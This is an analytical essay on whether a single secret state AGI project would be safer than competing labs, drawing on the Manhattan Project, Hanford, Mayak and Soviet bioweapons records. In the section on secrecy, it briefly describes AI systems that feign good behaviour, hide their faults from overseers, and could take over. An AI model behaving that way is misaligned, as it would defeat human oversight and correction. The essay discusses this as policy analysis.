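# The safety records of secret state weapons programs as evidence on centralizing AGI development

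## The question and the programs it draws on

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that is at least as good as the best humans at all, or nearly all, cognitive tasks. A handful of companies are competing to build it. Some politicians, researchers and commentators would rather have a government build it in a single project. Supporters and opponents of that proposal both cite the history of secret weapons programs, most often the Manhattan Project, which produced the first atomic bombs. That history also includes the plutonium works at Hanford in the United States and Mayak in the Soviet Union, and the Soviet biological weapons program.

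Supporters of a single AGI project argue that a developer with no close competitor can take the time to be careful. Opponents answer that secret state weapons programs had no commercial competitors either, yet exposed workers and neighbours to dangers that officials then concealed. The factual question in this dispute is whether secret state programs took fewer or more risks than civilian industries in which firms compete.

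If they took fewer, that would be some reason to expect a government AGI project to be safer than the present race between companies. If they took more, the record would count against such a project. How much it counted would depend on which feature of those programs caused the harm and whether an AGI project would share it. The answer could also be mixed, since a program might have handled its bombs carefully but not its waste.

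### Terms

A centralized AGI project is a single project, run or directed by one or more governments, that replaces competing developers of AGI. A government laboratory that trained its own models alongside OpenAI and Google would not qualify, because it would be one more competitor. Competitive development is development by several organizations, usually companies, each trying to be first or to win customers. A secret state program is one that a government runs while hiding the work, and often the program's existence, from the public and most of the legislature.

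Risk-taking means accepting a chance of harm to workers, the public or the world in order to reach a goal sooner or more cheaply. How much harm results also depends on luck, so a count of deaths or of radiation released is only indirect evidence of how much risk the people in charge accepted. Two harms dominate the debate about AGI. One is loss of control, a catastrophe in which AI systems act against human intentions and nobody can stop them. The other is concentration of power, in which a small group uses AI to gain lasting control over everyone else.

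Race pressure is the incentive to cut precautions because a rival may get there first. It depends on what people believe about the rival, and they can be badly wrong. *The Manhattan Project* (Gosling 1999), a short history for the US Department of Energy, traces the American bomb effort to October 1939, when President Roosevelt approved research on uranium because he thought the country could not risk letting Hitler alone have such a weapon. German scientists did study fission, but they ended the war little nearer to a bomb than they began it. The Allies went on fearing a German bomb until an intelligence mission called ALSOS investigated in 1944. The example also shows a limit of centralization, since merging all of a country's developers into one removes domestic rivals but not foreign ones, real or imagined.

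Outside review means that competent people who do not answer to the project check a safety judgment. Both competence and independence are necessary. In *We Don't Need Another Manhattan Project*, the historian Alex Wellerstein (2013) writes that the Manhattan Project's leaders eventually let a few members of Congress in on the secret, and that these members' job was to approve further money and keep their colleagues quiet. They did not answer to the project, at least formally, but nobody had asked them to judge whether the work was safe, and they could not have done so. The project's own physicists were able to judge its safety, but they were not independent of it.

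### Three features that usually come together

Talk of "a Manhattan Project for AI" conflates three features: state ownership, secrecy, and the lack of a domestic rival. The twentieth-century weapons programs mostly had all three, but the three don't have to occur together. The Apollo program belonged to the state and had no American rival, yet it worked largely in public view. The Human Genome Project was government-run and open, and it had a domestic rival, the company Celera. American aircraft makers have competed against each other for secret military contracts. Private AI companies keep a good deal of their research secret without any government telling them to.

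State ownership, secrecy and the absence of a domestic rival could each affect safety in a different way. State ownership changes who pays for an accident and who can sue. Secrecy changes who can find out about a danger and object to it. The absence of a domestic rival changes how much a project stands to lose from a delay. Evidence that Hanford was dangerous does not by itself show which of these features was responsible, and a reformer might be able to keep one while dropping another. For example, an AGI project could in principle be state-run and have no domestic rival but still be open to inspectors.

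Even "state ownership" describes the Manhattan Project only loosely. Wellerstein describes the project as a collaboration between the military, civilian government, industrial contractors and academic scientists, and argues that it needed all four to work. The chemical company DuPont built Hanford and ran it during the war. If companies built AGI under government contract and officials made the main decisions, the arrangement would resemble the Manhattan Project more than a laboratory staffed by civil servants would.

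### The programs

The Manhattan Project grew out of a small government committee on uranium that first met in October 1939. The Army Corps of Engineers took over the work in 1942, aiming to build an atomic bomb before Germany could. According to Wellerstein, the project cost about $2 billion, five times the estimate that had won Roosevelt's approval, and employed around 125,000 people at its peak in June 1944. That was nearly one in a thousand Americans, and the vast majority of these workers did not know what they were working on.

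Officials also deliberately kept the project secret from Congress. Vannevar Bush, the engineer who oversaw wartime research for Roosevelt, told the president that defending the budget before an appropriations committee would be "ruinous to the essential secrecy" of the work, and the early money came from the president's discretionary funds. The secrecy was less effective against the Soviet Union, whose spies got deep inside the project.

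About 80 percent of the Manhattan Project's money went to the two sites that made the bomb's explosive material, Oak Ridge in Tennessee and Hanford in Washington State. Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory where physicists designed the bomb, took only about 4 percent, although popular accounts centre on it. The factories are therefore the first place to look for the project's effect on workers and neighbours.

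Hanford was the larger source of trouble. DuPont began building it beside the Columbia River in 1943, and its first large reactor started up in September 1944. Hanford made plutonium for the Trinity test and the Nagasaki bomb, and then for the Cold War arsenal into the late 1980s, using nine reactors in all. The public learned that Hanford existed in August 1945, but what it released into the air and the river stayed secret for much longer.

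Mayak, near the town of Kyshtym in the southern Urals, was the Soviet counterpart to Hanford. Tens of thousands of people, many of them prisoners, built it from 1945 onward. Its first reactor started in 1948 and supplied the plutonium for the first Soviet bomb test in August 1949. The staff lived in a closed city that Soviet maps did not show. The pressure to race was stronger than at wartime Hanford and better founded, because the United States already had the bomb and had used it.

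The Soviet military biological laboratories belonged to the Ministry of Defence. Soviet work on biological weapons began in the 1920s. After the Second World War, the ministry concentrated it at institutes in Kirov, Sverdlovsk and Zagorsk, where scientists prepared diseases such as anthrax, plague and smallpox for use in war.

Biopreparat was a newer arm of the same effort. The Soviet government set it up around 1973 as a civilian organization that supposedly made drugs and vaccines, and used it to bring modern genetics into weapons work. Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat official who moved to the United States in 1992, said it employed more than 30,000 people and the whole Soviet biological program about 60,000.

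The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons, in 1972. Biopreparat's managers were therefore hiding the fact that their program broke a treaty, and admitting to an accident would have meant admitting to the program. Hanford's managers were hiding the details of a lawful program. An AGI project might keep its details secret without hiding a treaty violation, and it would be a mistake to assume that both kinds of secrecy affect safety in the same way.

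### How the comparison entered AI policy

Calls for a new Manhattan Project are older than the AI race. Wellerstein found that the phrase was rare during the Cold War and spread after the Soviet Union fell. By 2013 someone called for one almost every week, for cancer, solar power, cybersecurity and nutritional supplements. Most of these people meant "a lot of government money" and had not thought about the project's other features. Wellerstein adds that nobody could have called publicly for the original, because the project's security officers would have silenced them.

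The phrase has had more official use in AI. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, argues that the comparison with nuclear weapons has prevailed over at least fifty other analogies for AI and is misdirecting policy. She cites two American examples. In its 2024 annual report, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to advanced AI and acquire it. In February 2025, the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, described the AI race as "Manhattan Project 2" in connection with a visit to Oak Ridge, where the original project enriched its uranium.

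Speed is the attraction in both cases. The commission wanted a program for racing, which is nearly the opposite of what people want when they favour a single project on safety grounds. Because the two groups can end up asking for the same institution, support for one idea is easily mistaken for support for the other.

In November 2025 President Trump signed an executive order creating the Genesis Mission, which the Department of Energy leads. Its launch, too, brought comparisons with the Manhattan Project, as Wilkinson (2026) notes in *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*. The resemblance is weak, because Genesis is a program for using AI in science and private companies are its suppliers. The Department of Energy's *FACT SHEET* (2026) gives the mission's aim as doubling the productivity and impact of American science within a decade, and lists 297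 research projects at 369 institutions, on subjects such as nuclear plant design and the simulation of electric grids. The companies have pledged $2.5 billion in computing, access to models and other support.

The mission also treats Congress in the opposite way to Bush. Darío Gil, the under secretary who directs it, told Wilkinson that he had "no bigger priority" than Congress, and he has been giving demonstrations to its committees, with limited success. Both chambers turned down a White House request for a $1.2 billion AI and quantum office at the department, and a Senate committee's draft bill in November 2026 capped mission-related work at roughly $468 million. By comparison, the Manhattan Project cost $2 billion, which would be more than $30 billion in today's money.

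### Where things stand in December 2026

The US government has announced no project to build AGI. This is weaker evidence that none exists than it would be for most kinds of program, since the Manhattan Project went unannounced for three years. Still, a secret project on the scale of the leading AI companies would need enormous data centers and many well-known researchers, whose absence people would probably notice. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov guessed that the Americans were working on a bomb because their physicists had stopped publishing on fission.

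The Trump administration uses "superintelligence" for AI of every kind, while AI researchers generally use it for systems far more capable than any human. A White House *Fact Sheet* (2026) of September 29 describes an order replacing the term "artificial intelligence", and Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* confirms that the change applies across the executive branch. The name of the Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced on October 4, 2026, could therefore easily suggest a centralized AGI project.

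The Force is a task force for coordinating federal AI policy. *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that Clayton leads it, that its members include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and the Pentagon's chief technology officer, and that it reports to Trump and his chief of staff. The announcement does not give it models to train or companies to run. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that by mid-October the Force had begun work and told AI laboratories to report incidents. That makes it a possible channel for outside review, but it answers to the president's office, and the announcement mentioned no independent technical body.

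Other government involvement also leaves the companies in charge of development. An executive order of June 2, 2026 set up a system that lets companies give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before wider release. Participation is voluntary, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* (2026). The same month, Trump directed defense and intelligence agencies to adapt the best commercial and open-source AI for their own use, in a national security memorandum summarized in another White House *Fact Sheet* (2026). Gibbons likens the heads of the leading companies to a president with sole authority over nuclear launch, because each alone decides whether to release models that could eventually harm millions.

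The closest thing to a government-built model is an Energy Department initiative under the Genesis Mission. In August, the department was still asking researchers and companies for advice on it, according to *DOE Seeks Input for Genesis Mission Initiative to Build Open-Weight AI Models* (Bennet, 2026). Anyone may download an open-weight model's trained parameters, so such a project would have state backing but very little secrecy, and it would compete with private models instead of replacing them.

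Proposals for public ownership have moved closer to the mainstream. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* that Trump spoke favourably in June 2026 of partial government ownership of AI companies, a rare point of agreement with Senator Bernie Sanders. A public stake in several companies would leave them competing and would not by itself make their work more secret. Ackerman (2026) argues for full nationalization in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, calling AI a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs cannot be trusted with. Nationalization would put the companies under state control, but the state would still have to decide separately whether to merge them into one project and whether to allow outside scrutiny.

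## The case that a single state project would take fewer risks

The safety argument for a single project is that competition discourages developers from being careful, even when they want to be. Suppose a developer's engineers ask for three more months to test a model, and a rival is two months behind. If the developer waits, the rival gets ahead, possibly with less testing. The developer has then lost its lead without making the world much safer.

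Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman built an early formal model of this problem in 2016, which *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) summarizes. In the model, each firm has a speed at which it could develop transformative AI if it took no precautions. A firm that cuts precautions is more likely to develop it first, which gives its competitors a reason to cut theirs.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a similar race among three labs during the period between AI that automates machine learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A lab that speeds up improves its odds of winning a commercial prize and bears only part of the danger it adds, because a catastrophe at any lab destroys what all three have at stake. When the labs race in the model, the period lasts 18 months and the chance of catastrophe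 is 75 percent. At the pace that would be best for the three labs jointly, the period lasts 69 months and the chance falls to about 4 percent.

Delay helps in Gan's model because safety research accumulates. A year of it cuts the danger at every later stage to about 36 percent of what it would have been. If researchers learned nothing in the extra time, going slower would only prolong exposure to dangerous systems. The 18 months and the 75 percent are also assumptions. Gan took them from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, then set the strength of the competition so that the labs would race at that speed. The model is better evidence for the mechanism than for the size of the effect.

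There is little experimental evidence. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), 338 people played a race in pairs. An unsafe move advanced a player 1.5 steps instead of one, but raised the chance of a setback if that player won or tied. The researchers' preregistered predictions failed. For example, players were no more careful when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent. Analyzing the data afterwards, the researchers found that players chose the unsafe move more often after an opponent had done so, and less often when they were ahead. The first pattern held up well across their statistical models, but the second was significant only in some. Real developers may have even less reason to hold back than the players did, because the setback affected only the player who had taken the risk, whereas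 an AGI catastrophe would affect everyone.

### Spending a lead

Merging the labs into a single project would remove domestic competition. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argues in *IV. The Project*, an essay from his 2024 series *Situational Awareness*, that the United States may want to "spend some of our lead" on solving safety problems, and that separate labs could do this only if they all slowed down together. In another essay in the series, he writes that a lead of one or two years would leave a reasonable margin for safety, while one or two months would leave none. With the longer lead, a project could take an extra six months for alignment research, which aims to make AI systems act as their developers intend.

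*What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), from Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI, also argues for a monopoly because of the "breathing space" it gives. It argues that pauses of only a few months could be very valuable, and that AGI arriving sooner would be an acceptable tradeoff for them. A single project could therefore move quickly through the early stages and slow down at the dangerous one.

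One argument for merging is that each separate project is another chance for somebody to build an uncontrollable system, even if nobody is rushing. If each project carried an independent 5 percent risk (an invented figure), three projects would carry a combined risk of about 14 percent. But projects that use similar methods would tend to fail or succeed together, which would shrink the difference. More projects would also make more attempts to find a method that works, and a lab that found one could share it.

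### Guarding secrets and ordering a halt

A lead in AI is worth little if a rival can steal the model's weights, the file of numbers that makes up the finished model. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) concludes that Chinese espionage has almost certainly penetrated every leading American lab. Aschenbrenner cites a security expert who thought that even after an all-out private security effort, China could probably still steal the weights if it made the theft its top priority. The expert thought that getting the chance of theft below 10 percent would more or less require a government project.

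Governments can vet staff intensively, threaten leakers with prison and guard data centers like military bases. Aschenbrenner also argues that competition discourages labs from tightening security. Precautions that slow a lab by 10 percent may put it at a disadvantage, even though the country would gain if every lab adopted them.

The last step in the case concerns who should have authority over safety decisions. In *IV. The Project*, Aschenbrenner imagines officials who must decide whether to delay the next training run by three months, with ambiguous safety measurements and news that China has stolen the current model and is racing ahead. He thinks regulation would be too slow for such decisions and that company executives should not make them. He argues that courts, constitutional limits and officers who refuse illegal orders have restrained governments for centuries, while the special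 governance arrangements of AI labs failed the first time they were tested. He is confident that relying on startups would be worse than a government project, though not that the project would be competent.

His example also shows that a merger might change little. The officials in it have no domestic competitor, but they are still racing, and the same authority can order either a halt or the next run. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable.

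### Three different proposals

People with quite different aims have found a government project attractive. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said in early 2026 that it "might be better if building AGI were a government project", according to Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI*. Aschenbrenner, Ackerman and Forethought explain the reasoning in more detail, though they would not all want the same institution.

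Aschenbrenner argues from national security, and describes his main claim as a prediction. He expected some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He thinks literal nationalization is possible, but that a joint venture between the labs, cloud companies and the government is more likely, similar to the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. The labs would merge more or less voluntarily, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* replies that most military technologies have not developed this way. If AGI becomes part of thousands of products, a government can keep its military secrets without controlling the whole industry that supplies it.

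Ackerman bases his argument on public sovereignty. *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026), a follow-up to the October 2026 column, says that the owners of AI companies should get nothing when the public takes over. Ackerman objects to a draft bill, backed by Anthropic, that would let regulators block a model only if it threatened to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or to cause $1 billion of damage. He reads this as permission for any lesser harm. He adds that people outside the labs cannot tell whether the companies are building something that could end humanity or merely exaggerating to investors.

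Ackerman proposes using the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national security. In *How To Expropriate An Artificial Intelligence Oligarchy*, from November 2025, he admits that the act may not permit outright seizure. The Supreme Court stopped President Truman from taking over the steel industry in 1952, and a year later Congress let the act's power to requisition property lapse. Ackerman therefore suggests using the act to set contract prices just short of confiscation. He wants to take power away from the owners and convert parts of the defense industry to other uses, so a secret laboratory run by the security services would be unlikely to satisfy him.

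Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) considers the possibility that the first AGI project gains such an advantage that it becomes, in effect, a world government. Company governance was not designed for political power, and a company's AGI might answer to its chief executive. The note argues that if this scenario is realistic, a government-led project becomes more desirable, as does sharing control among several democracies so that they can resist any member that turns authoritarian. It does not claim that such a project is best overall.

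Forethought's plan for an international project is more specific about who could order a halt. The United States would hold 52 percent of the votes, but major decisions would need a two-thirds majority and the agreement of two-thirds of the founding countries. The leaders of every founding country would have access to switches that shut down the project's data centers. Forethought concedes that such a project would be more bureaucratic than an American one, and that incompetence could lead to an AI takeover.

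### The Manhattan Project as a model

Supporters of a single project can cite the Manhattan Project as a success. It had money, many of the best physicists alive and the president's authority, and its scientists asked whether their bomb could ignite the atmosphere and end the world. Supporters can also cite the US Navy's reactor program, which has a reputation for safety.

The comparison with the Manhattan Project is now weakest on funding. The project cost 0.4 percent of American GDP at its peak, equivalent to about $100 billion a year today. That is roughly the yearly investment committed to Stargate, a single private data center venture, according to *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* in The New Atlantis.

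Aschenbrenner's own account of the Manhattan Project also shows that governments can be slow to act. Officials first gave Enrico Fermi, whose experiments were central early on, only $6,000, and for months they ignored a British report that a bomb was feasible. Leo Szilard, the physicist who had first pressed for the project, thought officials' slowness had delayed it by at least a year. Aschenbrenner also recommends against repeating the project's secrecy toward Congress and even the vice president, and proposes that the Senate confirm the officials in charge of an AGI project.

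His best example of useful secrecy comes from 1940. Fermi found that graphite could work as a moderator, the material that slows neutrons in a reactor, and Szilard persuaded him not to publish. A German physicist then measured graphite wrongly and, with no published result to check against, helped turn the German program toward heavy water. If the story is right, secrecy made a decisive difference. But Fermi withheld his result voluntarily, two years before the Army took over, and Soviet spies obtained the Army project's secrets despite its security officers.

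The people running the Manhattan Project also believed they had a rival. Their caution about the risk of igniting the atmosphere is evidence that a hurried secret program can take one extreme risk seriously, but it isn't evidence of how a project without rivals would behave.

### Would a merger end the race?

In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson find it very unclear whether centralizing would be good, but lean against it because it would concentrate power. They accept that a single project would reduce racing between Western companies, but doubt it would do so by much. Teams inside the project could still race each other. Competition can also reward safety, since rivals have reasons to scrutinize each other's systems, publish safety research and sell safer products. The incentive to sell safer products works only where customers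 can tell which product is safer. Customers will notice a model that often makes things up, but not one that would deceive them only in rare circumstances.

Hadshar and Davidson's main alternative to a single project is regulation, and Gan's model supports them here. The 69-month pace in the model comes from a rule that binds all the labs. A single owner would have the same reason to choose that pace, but the labs don't have to merge to reach it. However, no such rule exists. In September 2026, six leading AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which provides for safety controls and audits but doesn't limit speed. Gan finds that the accord would not slow the race, and that one lab holding back achieves much less than a common rule. Hadshar and Davidson list the difficulty of good regulation among the ways they could be wrong.

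China is the larger problem for the race argument. Pooling American chips should speed up American development and lengthen the lead, which would allow a longer pause. But China might respond by pooling its own resources. The table illustrates this with invented numbers, which are the months from today until each developer reaches AGI at full speed. The last column shows how long the leader could spend on safety before its nearest rival caught up.

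| Arrangement | Leader | Nearest rival | Months to spare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competing US companies, no common rule | 24 | 26 (US company) | 2 |
| US companies under a common rule | 24 | 33 (China) | 9 |
| One US project, China does not react | 20 | 33 (China) | 13 |
| One US project, China pools its resources too | 20 | 28 (China) | 8 |
| The same, with two months lost to the merger | 22 | 28 (China) | 6 |

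Pooling adds four months to the lead over China and China's reaction removes five, so the merger shortens the lead by a month. The single project still has more time to spare than a company with a domestic rival two months behind, but less than the companies would have under a common rule, assuming the rule alarmed China less than a merger would. With these numbers, the case for centralizing depends on whether the realistic alternative is regulated or unregulated competition.

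To take fewer risks, the project would also have to use its longer lead to slow down at the crucial moment. Hadshar and Davidson point out that this could become politically harder if a government created the project to beat China. They add that China might try to delay the Americans, for example by blockading Taiwan, where most advanced chips come from.

Theft of the model weights could erase the lead, and Hadshar and Davidson think centralizing could make theft either harder or more likely. A single project would have fewer security systems to defend and better access to government protection. It would also be a more tempting target, and might provoke serious attacks earlier, before its defenses were ready. If it grew large enough, it could have more staff and buildings to protect than the separate companies had. The government could also provide or require strong security at several companies.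 Hadshar and Davidson conclude that centralizing is more likely to keep the weights from weaker thieves than from China, which has the skill to attack a well-defended project and would have a stronger motive to do so.

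## The case that secret state projects take more risks

Vetting staff and punishing leaks help prevent theft, but they also reduce the number of people who can catch a mistake. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who directs the AI Futures Project, builds on this point in the project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*. He guessed that companies at the time typically had a new capability for three to nine months before announcing it. He expects the leaders of an AGI project to keep quiet for longer, because they would fear a public backlash, competitors racing harder, and orders to stop. Secrecy would also be easier for them, since fewer humans would need to know if AI did the research.

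Only a few dozen people would then be working out whether the newest systems were trustworthy. An equally small group of company leaders and White House officials would read their reports and decide which warnings to take seriously. In Kokotajlo's examples, they would have to judge whether a model that behaves well might be pretending, and whether to retrain it so that people could monitor its thoughts, which might take a lot of time and money, produce a weaker system, and still not work. The officials could call in outside specialists, but each one might leak information, so he expects them to call in few.

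He also thinks company leaders would want the president involved, even if their own motives were bad. A president who knew nothing about the project might shut it down after hearing from a whistleblower, while one who had already agreed to help keep the technology from China would probably see the whistleblower as a traitor.

Kokotajlo forecasts that this arrangement will most likely end with superhuman AI that is misaligned, meaning its goals differ from the ones it should have, while the people in charge believe nothing is wrong. Some faults would lead a system to hide them, and one such fault could be catastrophic once the system was more capable than its overseers. He estimates that openness would put 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower into checking for faults. That is a guess about effort, and nobody knows how many more faults the extra people would find.

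The argument applies to a secretive company as much as to a government laboratory, and some of what it describes already happens. In Planned Obsolescence's *total research transparency would be nice*, an evaluator at METR, a nonprofit that assesses AI models, describes reporting on the risk of losing control of AI companies' systems. METR had to justify each piece of information it wanted to publish, and the companies could redact what they liked. For months, only a few METR staff could discuss all the evidence. A friend of the evaluator compared the process to checking a building's security without blueprints, by asking the owners whether they knew of any unlocked doors.

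### What a state adds

An argument against state projects in particular has to start from things that governments can do and companies can't, such as acting as both developer and safety inspector. A chemical company answers to inspectors from an agency that doesn't depend on the plant's profits. In a secret state program, the department that wants the product may also decide whether the work is safe enough.

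Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, quotes the economist Alfred Kahn on a milder version of this problem. Kahn observed that regulators responsible for an industry's performance come to equate the public interest with the interests of the companies they rely on. He later worked on reforming the agency that set American airline routes and fares, and concluded that abolishing it was the only effective solution. If an agency that only regulates an industry can lose its impartiality, a department that owns a project and needs it to succeed would find it even harder to stay impartial.

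Governments can also keep the people they endanger from finding out. People can't sue over toxic exposure they don't know about, and voters can't punish officials for decisions they never hear about. Companies hide dangers too, but they can't classify their documents or imprison an employee for showing them to a journalist. The courts and constitutional limits that Aschenbrenner trusts, described above, can restrain the project only if judges and legislators know what it is doing.

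A national-security mission also makes objections look disloyal. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist at Los Alamos, resigned in late 1944 after learning that Germany had no bomb program to deter. According to Daniel Ellsberg, a nuclear war planner who later became a whistleblower, officials threatened to deport Rotblat if he told colleagues why he was leaving. In July 1945, 70 scientists signed a petition by Szilard against using the bomb unless Japan had refused to surrender. The petition never reached President Truman. Common Dreams' *No, We Don’t Need a New Manhattan Project for AI* argues that wartime secrecy suppressed such dissent. But Rotblat objected to the purpose of the work and Szilard to the use of the bomb, so their treatment is only indirect evidence of how the project would have handled a warning about an accident.

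### Critics with other reasons

Several well-known critics of a Manhattan Project for AI make only part of this argument, or don't make it at all. Gibbons, for example, compares AI chief executives to a president with sole launch authority because she objects to leaving enormous responsibility with one person. She notes that some other nuclear-armed countries require more than one person to agree to a launch, and she wants the US government to have time to deal with the dangers of AI. Her reasoning counts against a project whose director answers only to the president, but not against government control in general.

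In *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, Chessen and Martell (2025) support a large state program but object to secrecy and military control. Chessen is a former diplomat, and Martell was the Pentagon's first chief digital and AI officer. They expect a secret, centralized project to concentrate power, make the public suspicious of AI and provoke a race with China, which is very good at building power stations and data centers. They would rather copy the Apollo program, with civilian leadership and public research.

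Their evidence on trust comes from nuclear power. They count 11 deaths from it in the United States over 70 years, yet the public came to distrust it, partly because of its association with weapons. This is a reason to expect a backlash against AI built by a secret project, whether or not the project had more accidents. Apollo is also an imperfect model for safety. Three astronauts died in a fire during a launch rehearsal in 1967, when NASA was hurrying to reach the moon by the end of the decade.

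Thierer objects to state ownership, including partial stakes. He expects officials to pick winners, companies to court politicians, innovation to slow, and governments to pressure companies over their models' output. He points out that the Trump administration used its special stake in U.S. Steel to stop the company from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois. He says almost nothing about accidents or secrecy. He wants to leave AI to competitive markets, which supporters of a single project blame for making developers careless.

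### Racing against nobody

Haydn Belfield, a researcher on catastrophic risks, argues that American experts twice hurried to build terrible weapons because they believed in a race that wasn't happening. *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2022) describes both cases.

Fear of a German bomb drove Szilard and most of his colleagues, but that fear had lost its basis by June 1942, when Hitler decided against an all-out effort to build one. His armaments chief and his physicists thought a bomb would take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and Germany needed the materials and workers elsewhere. Most of the Manhattan Project's spending came after that decision. Szilard later called his part in the project the greatest mistake of his life.

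In the late 1950s, Ellsberg was an analyst at RAND, a research institute that advised the US Air Force. He and his colleagues believed from secret intelligence reports that the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental missiles. The Air Force and the CIA had predicted several hundred Soviet missiles by 1960 or 1961. The Army and Navy doubted this supposed "missile gap", but officials sidelined them. A new estimate in 1961, classified above top secret, put the number of Soviet missiles at four, compared with about forty American ones. Ellsberg wrote that he and his colleagues had worked obsessively on the wrong problem and had made the world less safe.

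The Soviet biological program may be a third case. Soviet leaders assumed that the United States would cheat on the 1972 treaty, although President Nixon had ended the American program in 1969.

Belfield accepts that the physicists were right to hurry in 1942, given what they knew, but argues that secrecy helps such errors last, because the people who could correct them lack access, and those with access risk their careers by objecting. The two American cases support this only partly, because good information may not be enough to stop a project once people have committed to it. Rotblat's colleagues could have learned what he learned about Germany, but they stayed. In October 1961, four months after the new missile estimate, a senior Pentagon official signalled in a speech that the United States was ahead, but the American build-up continued.

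Secrecy can also lead to complacency. American officials expected the Soviet Union to need about a decade to build an atomic bomb, but it took four years. The historian Vince Houghton blames decentralized intelligence for poor estimates of Soviet progress. In *Book Review Roundtable Nuclear Spies*, a discussion of Houghton's book, the reviewer Rovner instead blames the growing barriers that kept out scientists outside the government.

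The same dispute now exists about China. Vagle (2026), in *Fear of China's AI Is the New Missile Gap*, argues that people who expect China to win if American developers slow down are misreading China's capabilities. If Vagle is right, a government project created to beat China could cut precautions for no reason. But the missile gap is not evidence about China's AI, and the Soviet bomb shows that a real rival can be closer than officials think.

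### What openness would cost

The main objection to this case is that openness gives rivals and criminals information they need. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord 2022) describes how Szilard tried in early 1939 to persuade physicists not to publish on nuclear chain reactions. A French team published anyway, showing in an article of April 22 that uranium released enough neutrons to sustain a chain reaction. German officials met secretly to discuss fission on April 29, and a secret project in the war office followed immediately.

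The timing suggests that the article helped set off the German effort, though it doesn't prove it. Silence probably would not have worked for long, since secrecy protects an idea best when rivals would struggle to find it themselves. Once physicists knew about fission, Fermi, Oppenheimer and the leader of the French team all thought of the chain reaction independently within about a week.

Model weights need more protection than ideas do, because a thief who copies them avoids the whole cost of training. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) cites a RAND finding, consistent with the view of Aschenbrenner's security expert, that companies may be unable to keep determined states out without government help. Someone who wants openness about safety therefore still needs to keep the weights secret, possibly with a government's help.

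Kokotajlo used to think openness was bad for humanity. He expected it to intensify the race, so that the winner would be somebody who cut corners on safety or used AGI to seize power. He changed his mind because he came to believe rivals were already racing about as hard as they could, and that the Chinese government would learn what was happening even if the American public didn't. He notes that Stalin knew more about the Manhattan Project than Congress did. He had also assumed it was enough for good people to reach AGI first, but now thinks they too would be tempted to abuse their power.

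He proposes a compromise in which developers would publish what their latest systems can do, along with a safety case, an evidence-based argument that a system is not dangerous. At least 10,000 outside researchers would study the models through monitored access, and employees could criticize the safety case publicly, but the weights would stay secure. The same few people would still make the decisions, but they would hear from many more critics first. An earlier proposal by Kokotajlo and the policy writer Dean Ball, in the Foundation for American Innovation's *4 ways to advance transparency in frontier AI development*, would have companies disclose that they had reached a major new capability but not how.

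One commenter on *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* replied that American companies don't spy on each other as well as the Soviet Union spied on Los Alamos, so publishing a company's internal results would tell its rivals something new, such as which research directions work. Others answered that close monitoring could limit misuse, and that it is unclear whether a leading company would spend more on safety if its rivals were further behind. Another commenter doubted that openness would prevent concentration of power, because whoever sets the system's goals holds the power and a president could take control.

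Kokotajlo's team has since gone further with its 2026 "Plan A", under which the United States and China would regulate AI jointly and open nearly all AI research to everyone, while keeping the weights locked away even from researchers. Planned Obsolescence warns that this would wipe out extremely valuable trade secrets and much of the American lead over China. In an August 2026 interview with Lawfare, Kokotajlo ranked loss of control as the most serious problem and concentration of power second. If that ranking is right, giving up some of the lead could be worthwhile, provided the extra scrutiny exposes faults and China keeps to the deal.

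### What the record should look like if the case is right

If secrecy and state control lead to more risk-taking, the histories of the weapons programs should show a particular pattern:

- Managers knew about serious dangers and didn't tell the workers and neighbours who faced them. Harm that nobody at the time could have foreseen would not count.
- The public learned about the worst accidents and releases years late, and precautions improved once it did.
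- Managers overruled their own experts when a precaution would have slowed production. They may have listened when caution cost little, so one careful safety study would not refute the case.
- Carelessness outlasted the emergency. If precautions improved when the race eased but the secrecy remained, haste would be the better explanation.
- Competing civilian industries with comparable hazards did less harm for the amount they produced, or corrected their mistakes sooner.

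A secret program that stopped dangerous work on its own experts' advice, despite a substantial delay, would count against the case. So would an industry of competing companies that hid known dangers for as long as the weapons programs did. But historians can study only the secrets that have come out. Some accidents may still be hidden, and safe programs may have attracted little attention.

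## How Los Alamos checked whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere

The Manhattan Project's physicists correctly concluded that their bomb could not ignite the atmosphere, but they did so in secret and without any measurements of the reaction they feared. The detailed written argument that people now cite dates from a year after the first test.

### From Berkeley to Trinity

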